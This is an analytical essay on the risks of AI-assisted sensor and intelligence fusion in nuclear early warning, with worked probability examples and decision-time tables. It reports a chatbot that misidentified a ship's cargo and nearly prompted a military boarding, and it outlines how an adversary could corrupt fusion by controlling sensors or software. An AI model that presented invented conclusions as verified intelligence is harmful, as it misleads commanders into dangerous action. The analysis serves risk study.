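How much performance drops when images are corrupted varies greatly with the task. *REOBench* (2025) tested models for analyzing satellite photographs on six tasks with 12 types of image corruption, and found drops ranging from under 1 percent to over 20 percent. *ReSUL* (2026) describes a selective defense, in which a system decides separately for each part of a scene whether to keep, ignore or repair a sensor's data, so that a fault in one area doesn't force it to discard everything from that sensor.

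The scores do not transfer to missile warning. Road scenes and satellite photographs contain many objects with complicated shapes, while a warning satellite looks for a few bright, moving sources. Crews and software can follow those sources for minutes and check whether they move as missiles must, which should make brief errors easier to reject. But the civilian researchers had large collections of labeled scenes for measuring the damage and training models to correct it, and warning engineers have no such collections for the rare events that cause false alarms.

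The weaknesses behind the scores could appear in any fusion model. A model could learn to depend too heavily on one sensor, or combine two accurate inputs badly because it has misaligned them. Engineers could test a warning system for both weaknesses by degrading or shifting each input in recordings of ordinary launches, which requires no data from a real attack.

### How many corrupted sensors fusion can tolerate

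The simplest fusion centers count how many sensors report an event. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the formulas for rules that require reports from all the sensors, some minimum number of them, or any one of them. The table applies these formulas to three independent sensors that each detect 90 percent of attacks and give a false report once in 1,000 harmless events. It also shows what happens if one sensor always gives the same answer because of a fault or an attacker.

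| Reports needed for an alarm | False alarms, all sensors sound | False alarms, one always reports "launch" | Attacks detected, all sensors sound | Attacks detected, one always reports "no launch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 73% | 0% |
| At least two | about 3 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 | 97% | 81% |
| Any one | about 3 in 1,000 | every event | 99.9% | 99% |

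Requiring all three sensors to report a launch gives the best protection against a sensor stuck on "launch", but it lets one sensor stuck on "no launch" block every warning. The two-out-of-three rule still works after either failure, although a sensor stuck on "launch" makes false alarms nearly 700 times as common.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, considered a fusion center that receives a "yes" or "no" from each of many sensors and knows what fraction of them an attacker controls, but not which ones. They proved that once the attacker controls half the sensors, the reports can become worthless, so that no rule for combining them helps.

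Suppose uncompromised sensors report a launch in 90 percent of attacks and 10 percent of harmless events, so a "launch" report has a likelihood ratio of 9. An adversary makes the compromised sensors reverse their findings, so they report a launch in 10 percent of attacks and 90 percent of harmless events. If a quarter of the sensors are compromised, a randomly chosen report will be "launch" 70 percent of the time in an attack and 30 percent of the time otherwise, and its likelihood ratio falls to 2.3. If half are compromised, both figures are 50 percent and the ratio is 1. The fusion center can then do no better than the prior probability, which in nuclear warning would be whatever strategic warning had already led leaders to expect.

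An attacker who controls more than half of the sensors would reverse only some of their reports, to keep the likelihood ratio at 1, where the reports give no evidence either way. If the attacker reversed every report, the fusion center could recover information by inverting the majority result.

The proof assumes that all the sensors are equally accurate, that their errors are independent and that the fusion center is sound. It also assumes that each compromised sensor has access only to its own observations. If compromised sensors somehow had access to the truth and always reported the opposite, compromising 44 percent of all the sensors would be enough in this example.

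Missile warning does not closely match this model, since it relies on a few expensive systems of different types. But having so few makes the limit more worrying, because with one satellite feed and one radar feed, a single corrupted feed is half of the evidence. The structure of the network also matters. *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks* (2014) studies sensors that report through layers of other nodes. In its example, two top nodes each collect reports from three others, which each collect from two more. If a top node could alter everything it passed on, an attacker who controlled one would control half of the reports. In a centralized warning system, all of the reports pass through the fusion software, so an attacker who controlled it could alter any of them.

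Defenders can do better if they learn which sensors to distrust. *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks* proposes a reputation scheme that can identify compromised nodes even when the fusion center can learn nothing from the combined reports. The thousands of launches that American crews observe each year give them many chances to compare each sensor's reports with what happened. However, a patient attacker could avoid this check by letting a compromised sensor build an excellent reputation over years of accurate reports, then falsifying its reports only in a crisis. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* allows for compromised sensors that escape detection by reporting truthfully some of the time.

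### Errors that pass between linked systems

A fused picture is often an input to another program. Shanahan argues that errors from flawed models or an adversary's manipulation could spread through linked military systems, especially where human oversight is weak. He writes that once several AI models feed one another, even a minor error could have disproportionate consequences. His warning covers systems that seem remote from nuclear weapons, such as the image-recognition models in Project Maven and language models used for planning.

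Suppose an image model identifies some vehicles as missile launchers. A second program infers from this that a missile unit has left its base, and a language model infers from the departure that the country is preparing for war. If each step is right 90 percent of the time when its input is right, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. But if each program passes on its conclusion without the uncertainty, the final assessment may still show 90 percent confidence.

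Loops are worse than chains because they can cause double counting. If a second system copies the first one's assessment and sends it back, the first may count it as new evidence, even though nobody has observed anything new.

Shanahan's argument is a forecast, and he gives no example of an AI error that spread this way. He also accepts that some of the effects may not differ much from those of the pre-AI era. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support this, since wrong data passed between command posts without AI. AI adds more links and produces outputs that are harder to trace to their sources. The links can spread corrections as quickly as errors, but only if each system records which reports its conclusions depend on.

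### The case for cross-checking

The best reply to these concerns is that combining sensors makes deception harder. To imitate a missile convincingly, an adversary would have to produce both the heat that satellites expect and the echo that radars expect, and make the two match in location, timing and speed.

Research on autonomous vehicles partly supports this. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defenses and found that fooling one component does not necessarily harm the whole vehicle. A false reading affects how the vehicle moves only if it survives fusion and every later stage, and practical limits on what an attacker can do to a sensor stop many attacks earlier. But they also found that later stages can amplify an error. Tracking software can turn an intermittent false detection into a continuous track, and prediction software can turn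 a distant false object into an apparent collision. Missile warning software also tracks objects and predicts their paths, so it could amplify a false detection in the same way.

Cross-checking protects against deception of the sensors, and an AI system can do it faster and more consistently than a crew. It offers much less protection against an intruder who alters the fusion software, because the intruder would not need to deceive any sensor. Zhou and colleagues did not test attacks on fusion software or communication links, so the models' resistance to false radar points does not show that they would withstand such attacks. Saltini recommends running redundant systems alongside AI so that one failure does not disable the whole system. For a fused warning picture, that would mean keeping direct sensor feeds like those that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

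## Ambiguous pictures and mistaken intelligence

A fused picture can mislead leaders even when every sensor works and nobody has tampered with the data. A false positive is a wrong report that better data can expose. A picture is ambiguous when the evidence fits both a hostile and a harmless explanation, and this may happen even if every report is correct. In that case, confirming that the event took place does not show whether it was hostile.

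Ambiguous evidence is about as probable if there is an attack as if there is none, which means that its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. It barely changes the odds of an attack, so leaders fall back on what they believed beforehand, which may be mistaken.

### Correct detections with two meanings

Russia's Iskander system launches short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The missile flies in much the same way with either warhead, so even if satellites and radars both detect a launch and the software correctly identifies an Iskander, their measurements cannot distinguish a nuclear attack from a conventional one. A display could correctly put the chance of a launch at 99.9 percent, but the chance that the warhead is nuclear would depend entirely on other information, such as Russia's record of firing Iskanders at Ukraine with conventional warheads.

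Wider intelligence may help distinguish nuclear launches from conventional ones. Suppose a country stores its nuclear warheads away from its missile units, and a convoy leaves the storage site before 80 percent of nuclear launches but only 4 percent of conventional ones. Seeing a convoy would multiply the odds that a missile is nuclear by 20, and seeing none would divide them by about five. This is a good argument for fusion, because software could monitor the storage sites for weeks and link a convoy to a later launch, which a missile-warning crew has no time to do.

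The dispersal of mobile missiles from their bases is harder to interpret. In a hypothetical case, a government disperses its missiles 90 percent of the time when it is planning an attack, 60 percent of the time when it fears one, and 1 percent of the time in a calm period. Dispersal then has a likelihood ratio of 90 as evidence of a planned attack if the alternative is calm, but only 1.5 if the alternative is fear of an attack.

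Either figure can be correct, depending on what "no attack" means. Engineers training a network to distinguish attack preparations from normal activity would give it mostly calm examples, since most of the past was calm. But in a crisis, the realistic alternative to a planned attack is a frightened government, so the network would overstate the evidence for an attack 60-fold, even if its sensors and arithmetic were faultless.

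The loss of a warning satellite is ambiguous in another way. The satellite may have broken down, or an enemy may have disabled it, either to help conventional missiles get through or to prepare for a nuclear attack. The loss also removes evidence that could have resolved the ambiguity, because the satellite can no longer show whether the enemy is launching missiles from its silos.

### The entanglement argument

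James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined this last problem in his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*. Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share delivery vehicles, command systems or supporting equipment. American early-warning satellites, an example SIPRI also uses, are entangled because they detect both nuclear and conventional attacks and can trigger missile defenses.

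Acton argues that in a conventional war China or Russia would have strong incentives to attack American early-warning equipment. Even a limited attack could weaken American monitoring of nuclear launches and make missile defenses less effective. He describes two new ways this could lead to nuclear war. In "misinterpreted warning", American leaders wrongly conclude that the enemy is blinding them in preparation for a nuclear strike. In the "damage-limitation window", they understand that the attack was conventional but fear losing the ability to limit the damage from a later nuclear strike, and feel pressure to act before that happens. He adds the older concern about crisis instability, in which a state uses nuclear weapons first because it fears losing them.

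Computer intrusions make the problem worse, because the victim may mistake spying for sabotage. In an example from SIPRI, a state uses AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of forces, and the victim responds as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. SIPRI thinks AI is especially likely to increase the danger if both sides believe that it makes such attacks more effective.

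There are reasons to doubt that the danger is large. If American defenses were shooting down conventional missiles during a war, an attack on the satellites that guide those defenses would have an obvious conventional purpose. American leaders could also afford to wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive a nuclear strike. This second point is a stronger argument against crisis instability than against misinterpreted warning, since leaders who felt no pressure to launch could still misread the attack and raise the alert level of their forces.

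In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only a partial test of how Russia would respond to such attacks, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russian leaders had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. An American or Chinese attack on the same radar would have been much more ambiguous.

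Technology has also changed since Acton wrote. Once the US Space Force has large groups of warning satellites in low orbits, losing one will matter less than it would with only a handful. The ground software that combines their data could then become the more valuable target. Acton describes a plausible route to nuclear war but gives no basis for estimating how often a conventional war would follow it.

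### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on September 18. The intelligence report concerned the ship's cargo. It was not a missile warning, and nobody thought a nuclear attack had begun. But the analyst who wrote it had used AI to combine intelligence from several sources, and the mistake almost led one nuclear-armed state to seize another's ship.

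The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), that intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program, and the analyst did not notice the mistake.

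The analyst then had AI rewrite these findings in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent the result to others in the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. The format added no evidence but removed a reason for doubt, since a commander who had received a chatbot's answer would probably have asked where it came from.

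Commanders treated the report as accurate and planned to intercept the ship. CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely. They learned that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

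Schuler doesn't say what prompted the late check, which affects how reassuring the check is. If a rule required officials to review the evidence before any boarding, the safeguard worked, but very late. If the check happened because one officer had doubts, another officer might not have made it. CNN's sources described similar past errors, and CNN reported that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

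CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official said the government's own tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. It is unclear how the chatbot went wrong. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning the model made up its conclusion, but the chatbot could instead have drawn a bad inference from real records. Links to the original documents would quickly expose an invention. A bad inference is harder to catch because the documents would exist, and somebody would have to judge whether they supported the conclusion.

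The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions about the incident.

Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate without restriction. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also wanted to know whether the government had kept other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting from the public. They argued that no intelligence report sent to users should contain AI-generated errors, particularly if it could prompt military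 action against a nuclear-armed adversary. Their letter shows how seriously they took the story, but it relied on press reports and so does not corroborate it.

Chinese analysts responded in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who said the advantages of military AI become risks when speed comes before verification. This was an academic's opinion, not a statement by the Chinese government.

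### How dangerous was it?

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war." Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, the fighting to spread, and one side to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps would have followed automatically. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident, which seems a better estimate of the most likely result.

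Analysts can also make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. The accusation angered China but did not lead to fighting. In 2026, however, one analyst with a chatbot was enough to produce a report during a war that looked ready to act on.

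The boarding would also have created an ambiguous picture for China. Chinese intelligence could have correctly observed American aircraft, armed boarders and a captured ship without knowing why the ship was boarded. China's leaders would have known, or could have found out, that the ship carried no nuclear components, so the American explanation would have looked like a pretext. They might reasonably have wondered whether the United States was starting a wider campaign against Chinese shipping. One country's mistaken intelligence can therefore make another country's strategic warning more alarming, even if the second country's sensors and analysts are all correct.

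### The school in Minab

A few weeks or months earlier, American forces appear to have made the opposite kind of error. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. It reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to *Letter re Minab 7.13.26* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. In preliminary findings, officials said the United States was responsible and blamed outdated intelligence, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

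The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of how this happened. The United States had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

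The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began vetting them. Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

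How much AI contributed to the Minab strike is disputed. The Maven Smart System included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The senators' letter about the ship cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data in the strike. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, not AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault.

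The official investigation could settle some of this. The Schiff letter cites press reports that investigators submitted their findings in April and that senior officials were still reviewing them in July. In June, according to AP, senators proposed withholding much of the travel money for the defense secretary's office until Congress received the unredacted report.

### Combining too much and too little

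| | Chinese ship | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A chatbot drew a false conclusion from several sources | A correct note never reached the target database |
| What commanders relied on | A new report in a standard format | An old entry in an official database |
| What could have exposed the error | Reading the evidence behind the report | Comparing the entry with the 2019 note or a recent map |
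| What happened | Officials stopped the boarding | The strike reportedly killed at least 175 people |

Minab is strong evidence for fusion. A program that connected the two systems could have displayed the 2019 note beside the target. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could also compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for human review. The 1995 alarm in Russia involved a similar failure, because Norway's notice about its research rocket never reached the radar crews. Fusion software could have attached that notice to the radar track within seconds.

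The ship is less clear-cut evidence for caution. If the chatbot just misread the manifest, it could have made the same mistake with one source. But combining more data also creates more coincidences. Suppose software compares 5,000 ships with 20 databases, and each comparison has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a spurious match. Its 100,000 comparisons will produce about ten false matches. Each could look like a discovery to an analyst who saw only the match and not the 99,990 comparisons that found nothing.

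The consequences of a false match depend on what the match is used for. If software wrongly matches a real military target to a school, someone has to spend time checking it, but if it wrongly matches a cargo ship to a nuclear weapons program, armed forces may act. A military could therefore get much of the benefit of fusion, at less risk, by using it to look for harmless explanations of apparent threats. In nuclear warning, software would automatically compare each apparent launch with test notices, space launch schedules and past reflections.

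An adversary who knew that the software searched for harmless explanations could cause a false negative by providing one, for example by announcing a space launch as cover for an attack. Designers can reduce this danger by letting a harmless explanation prompt questions but not cancel an alarm on its own.

### What one score or label can hide

The commanders in both cases relied on a short description, "nuclear weapons components" or "naval facility", and had little or no view of the evidence for it. A numerical score can hide just as much. Suppose that leaders put the odds that a rival is preparing an attack at 1 to 4, and two new intelligence reports arrive:

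| | Likelihood ratios | Combined odds | Odds if the first report is wrong | Odds if the second report is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that weakly agree | 2 and 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Reports that strongly conflict | 400 and 1/100 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 400 | 100 to 1 |

A program that multiplied the ratios would show a 50 percent chance of attack in both situations. In the first, the leaders know little, and discarding either report would change the estimate only modestly. In the second, one of the reports is almost certainly very misleading. Finding out which one would nearly settle whether there is an attack, so it makes sense to investigate the sources. A leader who saw only the 50 percent figure would have no reason to do so.

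Averaging hides disagreement. If five analysts each put the chance of an attack at 20 percent, the average is 20 percent. It is also 20 percent if four say zero and the fifth, who has read an intercept the others have not, says 100. A language model that merges their assessments into one paragraph might write "an attack is unlikely" in both cases.

People also keep using labels after contrary evidence appears. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes the confusion after the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. The Navy had misidentified an aircraft as an anti-ship cruise missile. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed a blue track, which marks a friendly aircraft, where the supposed missile was. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still did not order a cease-fire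 for almost five minutes.

There is still a good argument for short summaries, because a president cannot read 50 intelligence reports in a crisis. Human staff have always condensed them. Software could even make disagreement between sources easier to see than it is now, because it can calculate how far they conflict and how much the result would change without each one. Just one extra line in the table would show that the odds ranged from 1:400 to 100:1. The designers decide whether leaders see that line, and including it does not require a more capable model.

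### Fabricated evidence

Separate estimates for each source help only if the sources are genuine. During the Iran war, a video spread widely online that appeared to show the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* on fire. The news agency AFP found that it was AI-generated and matched an Instagram post from August 2025 made with Google's Veo 2 model, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*. A second popular video came from real Navy footage of a 2020 fire on a different ship in San Diego.

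Software that recognizes AI-generated images might catch the first video, but it would correctly classify the second as genuine, because only the claim about what it showed was false. To catch that, analysts would have to find out where and when the second video was filmed.

Fabrications like these could not easily enter tactical warning, which relies on the military's own satellites and radars. Strategic warning is more vulnerable, because intelligence agencies also draw on social media, news reports, commercial images and human informants. Someone could post a fake video of missile launchers leaving a base, or give an informant a forged order. A program that gathers open-source material might then add it to an assessment alongside real intercepts, and the final report might not distinguish between them. The ship report mixed open-source and classified information in this way, although there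 is no sign that anyone fabricated its evidence.

Copying makes a forgery look like stronger evidence. Suppose an analyst reasonably gives one unverified video a likelihood ratio of 2. If 20 accounts post copies of it and the software treats each as an independent report, the combined ratio will exceed one million. The correct ratio is still 2, or less if the video looks suspicious.

In December 2016 a website published an invented quotation in which a former Israeli defense minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by warning that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defense ministry said the quotation was fictitious, and nothing further happened. The incident involved no warning system or AI, but it shows that a senior official in a nuclear-armed state can believe a crude fabrication.

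Governments have good ways to check some claims. US Central Command answered the rumors about the carrier by publishing photographs of it. An agency that saw a video of missile launchers on the move could point a satellite at the base. A forger would find it very hard to make the satellite image, the radio traffic and the video all agree. Fusion helps because software can compare these sources quickly.

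Sensor fusion helps less with evidence about intentions. If a recording appears to capture a foreign leader ordering an attack, no satellite can show whether the conversation took place. A denial from the foreign government would prove little, because it would deny a real order too. An agency would have to judge the recording by how it was obtained and whether it fits other intercepts, and the agency might have nothing to compare it with.

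Widespread fabrication can also make people distrust genuine evidence. A government could then ignore a real warning or reject a true reassurance. Norway's notice in 1995, for example, would have been of little use to a Russian officer who believed it was forged.

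## How much time there is to decide, and what AI does to it

Officials can trace a video to its source or read the evidence behind a chatbot's report if they have a few hours, but a missile warning leaves them minutes. Decision time is the time left to judge the warning after detection and assessment and before the last moment to act. Under launch on warning, that moment comes well before impact, because the order must first reach the crews and the missiles must leave their silos.

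### A missile from Russia

Published estimates of an American president's decision time range from two minutes to more than 20. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed sequence of events for land-based Russian missiles. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985, a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis) also covers missiles from submarines off the American coast. The table shows Blair's times for the land-based missile and Marsh's for the submarine-launched one, in minutes after launch.

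| Stage | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Computers and crews make a first assessment | 1 to 4 | 2 to 2.5 |
| Staff contact the president and advisers | 4 to 9 | not included |
| A commander briefs the president | 9 to 10 | not included |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10 to 15 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| The president decides | 10 to 17 | 6 to 9 at best |
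| The order goes out and American ICBMs leave | 17 to 27 | last 3 to 6 minutes before impact |
| Warheads arrive | 27 to 30 | 12 |

All of these figures are estimates. The flight times are the most certain because they depend mostly on physics. The times for human tasks are much less certain because nobody has ever had to carry out the whole sequence.

In Blair's sequence, the president gets a briefing of about one minute on the threat, the options and the likely civilian deaths in Russia, then has seven minutes to decide. The briefing comes before any radar has detected the missiles. If the radars took the full 15 minutes to detect them, the president would have two minutes left once dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, was satisfied.

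Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. A timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) allows two to three minutes at best. Marsh calculated 14 to 21 minutes for a land-based missile, but her basic model set aside no time for reaching the president or explaining the options. It also allowed only three to six minutes to send the order and launch, compared with Blair's ten. Using Blair's figures for these steps would cut Marsh's estimate to between four and eight minutes, if staff contacted the president only after the radars had confirmed the attack.

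The launch itself is also hard to time. According to a 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019), American ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

### A missile from a submarine

A submarine can fire from much closer. Marsh put the flight time at nine to 12 minutes. With a 12-minute flight and a three-minute launch process, the president would have between zero and three minutes. Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic for the launch, given the shock and confusion a real order would cause, and that would leave the president no time to decide.

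By Blair's figures, the first American ICBM would launch 22 minutes after the enemy launch. An instant decision would save seven of those minutes, but the ICBM would still launch three minutes after an enemy missile with a 12-minute flight time had landed.

That first missile might hit Washington rather than the silos, which are far inland. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably escape detection throughout their flight, so there might be no warning.

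### India and Pakistan

SIPRI notes that the short distance between India and Pakistan leaves less time to decide and adds to the pressure to retaliate, but it does not give a figure in minutes. As a rough estimate, a missile on its most efficient path over a short distance flies for about √(2 × distance ÷ gravity), ignoring air resistance and engine burn time. That is a little over six minutes for the roughly 700 kilometers between Islamabad and New Delhi, and about four minutes for a target 300 kilometers away.

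A three-minute launch process would take almost half of the longer flight time and about three quarters of the shorter one. Detection, assessment and the decision would have to fit into the rest, which makes launch on warning barely practical. Leaders who wanted to act before impact would therefore be tempted to act before the enemy launched, based on strategic warning. However, SIPRI notes that radioactive fallout from an attack on a neighbor could drift back, which is one reason for restraint.

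False information can use up the time available for checking strategic warning. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) describe AI-generated audio in which a senior Pakistani commander appeared to declare a nuclear alert. It circulated within hours of Indian strikes on Pakistan on May 10, 2025. They write that such fabrications spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them.

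### When an alarm outlasts the time available

Officers resolve a false alarm when they establish that it is false. If they take longer than the decision time, the leader has to choose without knowing. Barrett and colleagues assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an alarm is equally likely to be resolved in the next minute however long it has already lasted. In that case:

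**share of false alarms still unresolved = e^(−time available ÷ average resolution time)**

If false alarms take three minutes on average to resolve, 37 percent remain unresolved after three minutes, 14 percent after six, and less than 1 percent after 15. The share still unresolved when time runs out depends only on the ratio of the decision time to the average resolution time, so resolving alarms twice as fast helps as much as doubling the decision time.

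NORAD held 255 conferences about possible threats in 1983, or about 21 every 30 days. At that rate, and with the same three-minute average, about eight alarms in a month-long crisis would outlast a three-minute window, and about three would outlast a six-minute window. In a crisis, officers might take such an alarm to the president even if only one sensor had raised it.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, studied this danger with a mathematical model of the steps from alarm to launch and NORAD's data on false alarms. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”*, based these decision times on the article's best guesses, with the pessimistic and optimistic values in brackets:

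| Apparent attack | Minutes if two sensor types must agree | Minutes if one sensor type is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles toward the United States | 15 (8 to 22.5) | 20 (15 to 25.5) |
| Submarine missiles toward the United States | 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3 (0 to 5.5) |
| Land-based missiles toward Russia | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Submarine missiles toward Russia | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

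Wallace and colleagues concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, which in these models means launching on evidence from one type of sensor. Wallace's team saw evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into this in a serious crisis. If so, they calculated, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

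That is the chance of a dangerous alarm, not of a war. Barrett and colleagues note that the article did not estimate how often crises occur, and a leader could refuse to launch even if nobody had resolved the alarm.

The result also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh criticized a 1984 model by two of the three authors for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm lasted too long. She attributed the growing number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and changed rules for calling a conference. Her first criticism may also apply to the 1986 article, which, according to Barrett and colleagues, treats an unresolved conference during a crisis much like an indication of attack.

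Marsh's own estimate was far more reassuring. She assumed one serious false alarm a year and required a second, from a different type of sensor, within 27 minutes of the first. That would happen on average about once in 19,500 years. If one sensor type were enough, a mistaken launch could come after as little as one year on average, though only if the alarm lasted and the president chose to act on it.

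The larger figure depends on the two sensor types failing independently. If one false alarm in 100 came from a fault that affected both, both would indicate a false attack about once a century. Waiting for the second sensor is still much safer than not waiting, but it uses about five minutes of the decision time for a land-based missile and all of it for a submarine-launched one.

### The case that AI gives leaders more time

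Messmer argues that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, because it recognizes patterns faster and analyzes more data than people can. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data and finds connections analysts might miss.

Faster processing could help with land-based missiles. In Blair's sequence, three minutes pass between detection and the first assessment. If software cut that to a few seconds and nothing else changed, the president would have almost ten minutes instead of seven. If false alarms took three minutes on average to resolve, the share still unresolved at the deadline would fall from about 10 percent to 4 percent.

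Faster processing would help much less with submarine missiles if the president waited for a second sensor. Radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, and software can't shorten that wait. In Marsh's model, faster processing could save only part of the half-minute that NORAD takes to assess the warning after the radar detects the missile.

Detecting a launch earlier would add little time, since satellites already detect one within about a minute. New satellites in lower orbits could follow a missile after its engines stop and before radars pick it up. That would improve the track, but if those satellites also relied on infrared, they would not provide the detection by a second physical effect that dual phenomenology requires.

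Strategic warning could provide hours to decide instead of minutes. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of preparations for an attack, so that staff can develop options and consult advisers before any missile is launched. Software that monitored an adversary's bases for weeks might provide that warning. But it would have to infer intent, which is the task sensor fusion does least reliably, and a mistake could trigger nuclear planning against a country that was not preparing to attack.

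Time saved in processing helps the president only if it leaves more time to decide. In Blair's sequence, contacting the president and advisers takes up to five minutes, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes ten. Fusion software would shorten neither step. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, both in exercises and in real events. Officers might also need the saved minutes to check the AI's output. Messmer warns that they may have too little time or information to challenge a neural network's mistake.

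The argument is strongest for false alarms, because an alarm that officers have dismissed takes up none of the president's time. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. AI could also look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. If such tools cut the average time to resolve an alarm from three minutes to one and a half, the share of alarms unresolved after three minutes would fall from 37 to 14 percent.

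A lower average can be misleading, however. Suppose that 90 percent of false alarms are easy and take one minute on average to resolve, while the other 10 percent are hard and take 21, for an overall average of three minutes. If AI resolves the easy ones in ten seconds and does nothing for the hard ones, the average falls by a quarter, but the share unresolved after six minutes barely changes, from 7.7 to 7.5 percent. The tools therefore need to be tested on the slowest alarms.

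### The case that AI takes time away

SIPRI argues the opposite, even about AI outside nuclear systems. It is concerned that decision-support software and automated weapons could push political and military leaders to react faster, making miscalculation more likely. Nazir and Imtiaz go further and write that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying systems designed to shorten the time between detection and decision.

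If computers finish the analysis sooner and the deadline stays the same, the leader gains time to decide, but the leader loses time if the deadline is moved up or if others expect a decision as soon as the analysis is ready.

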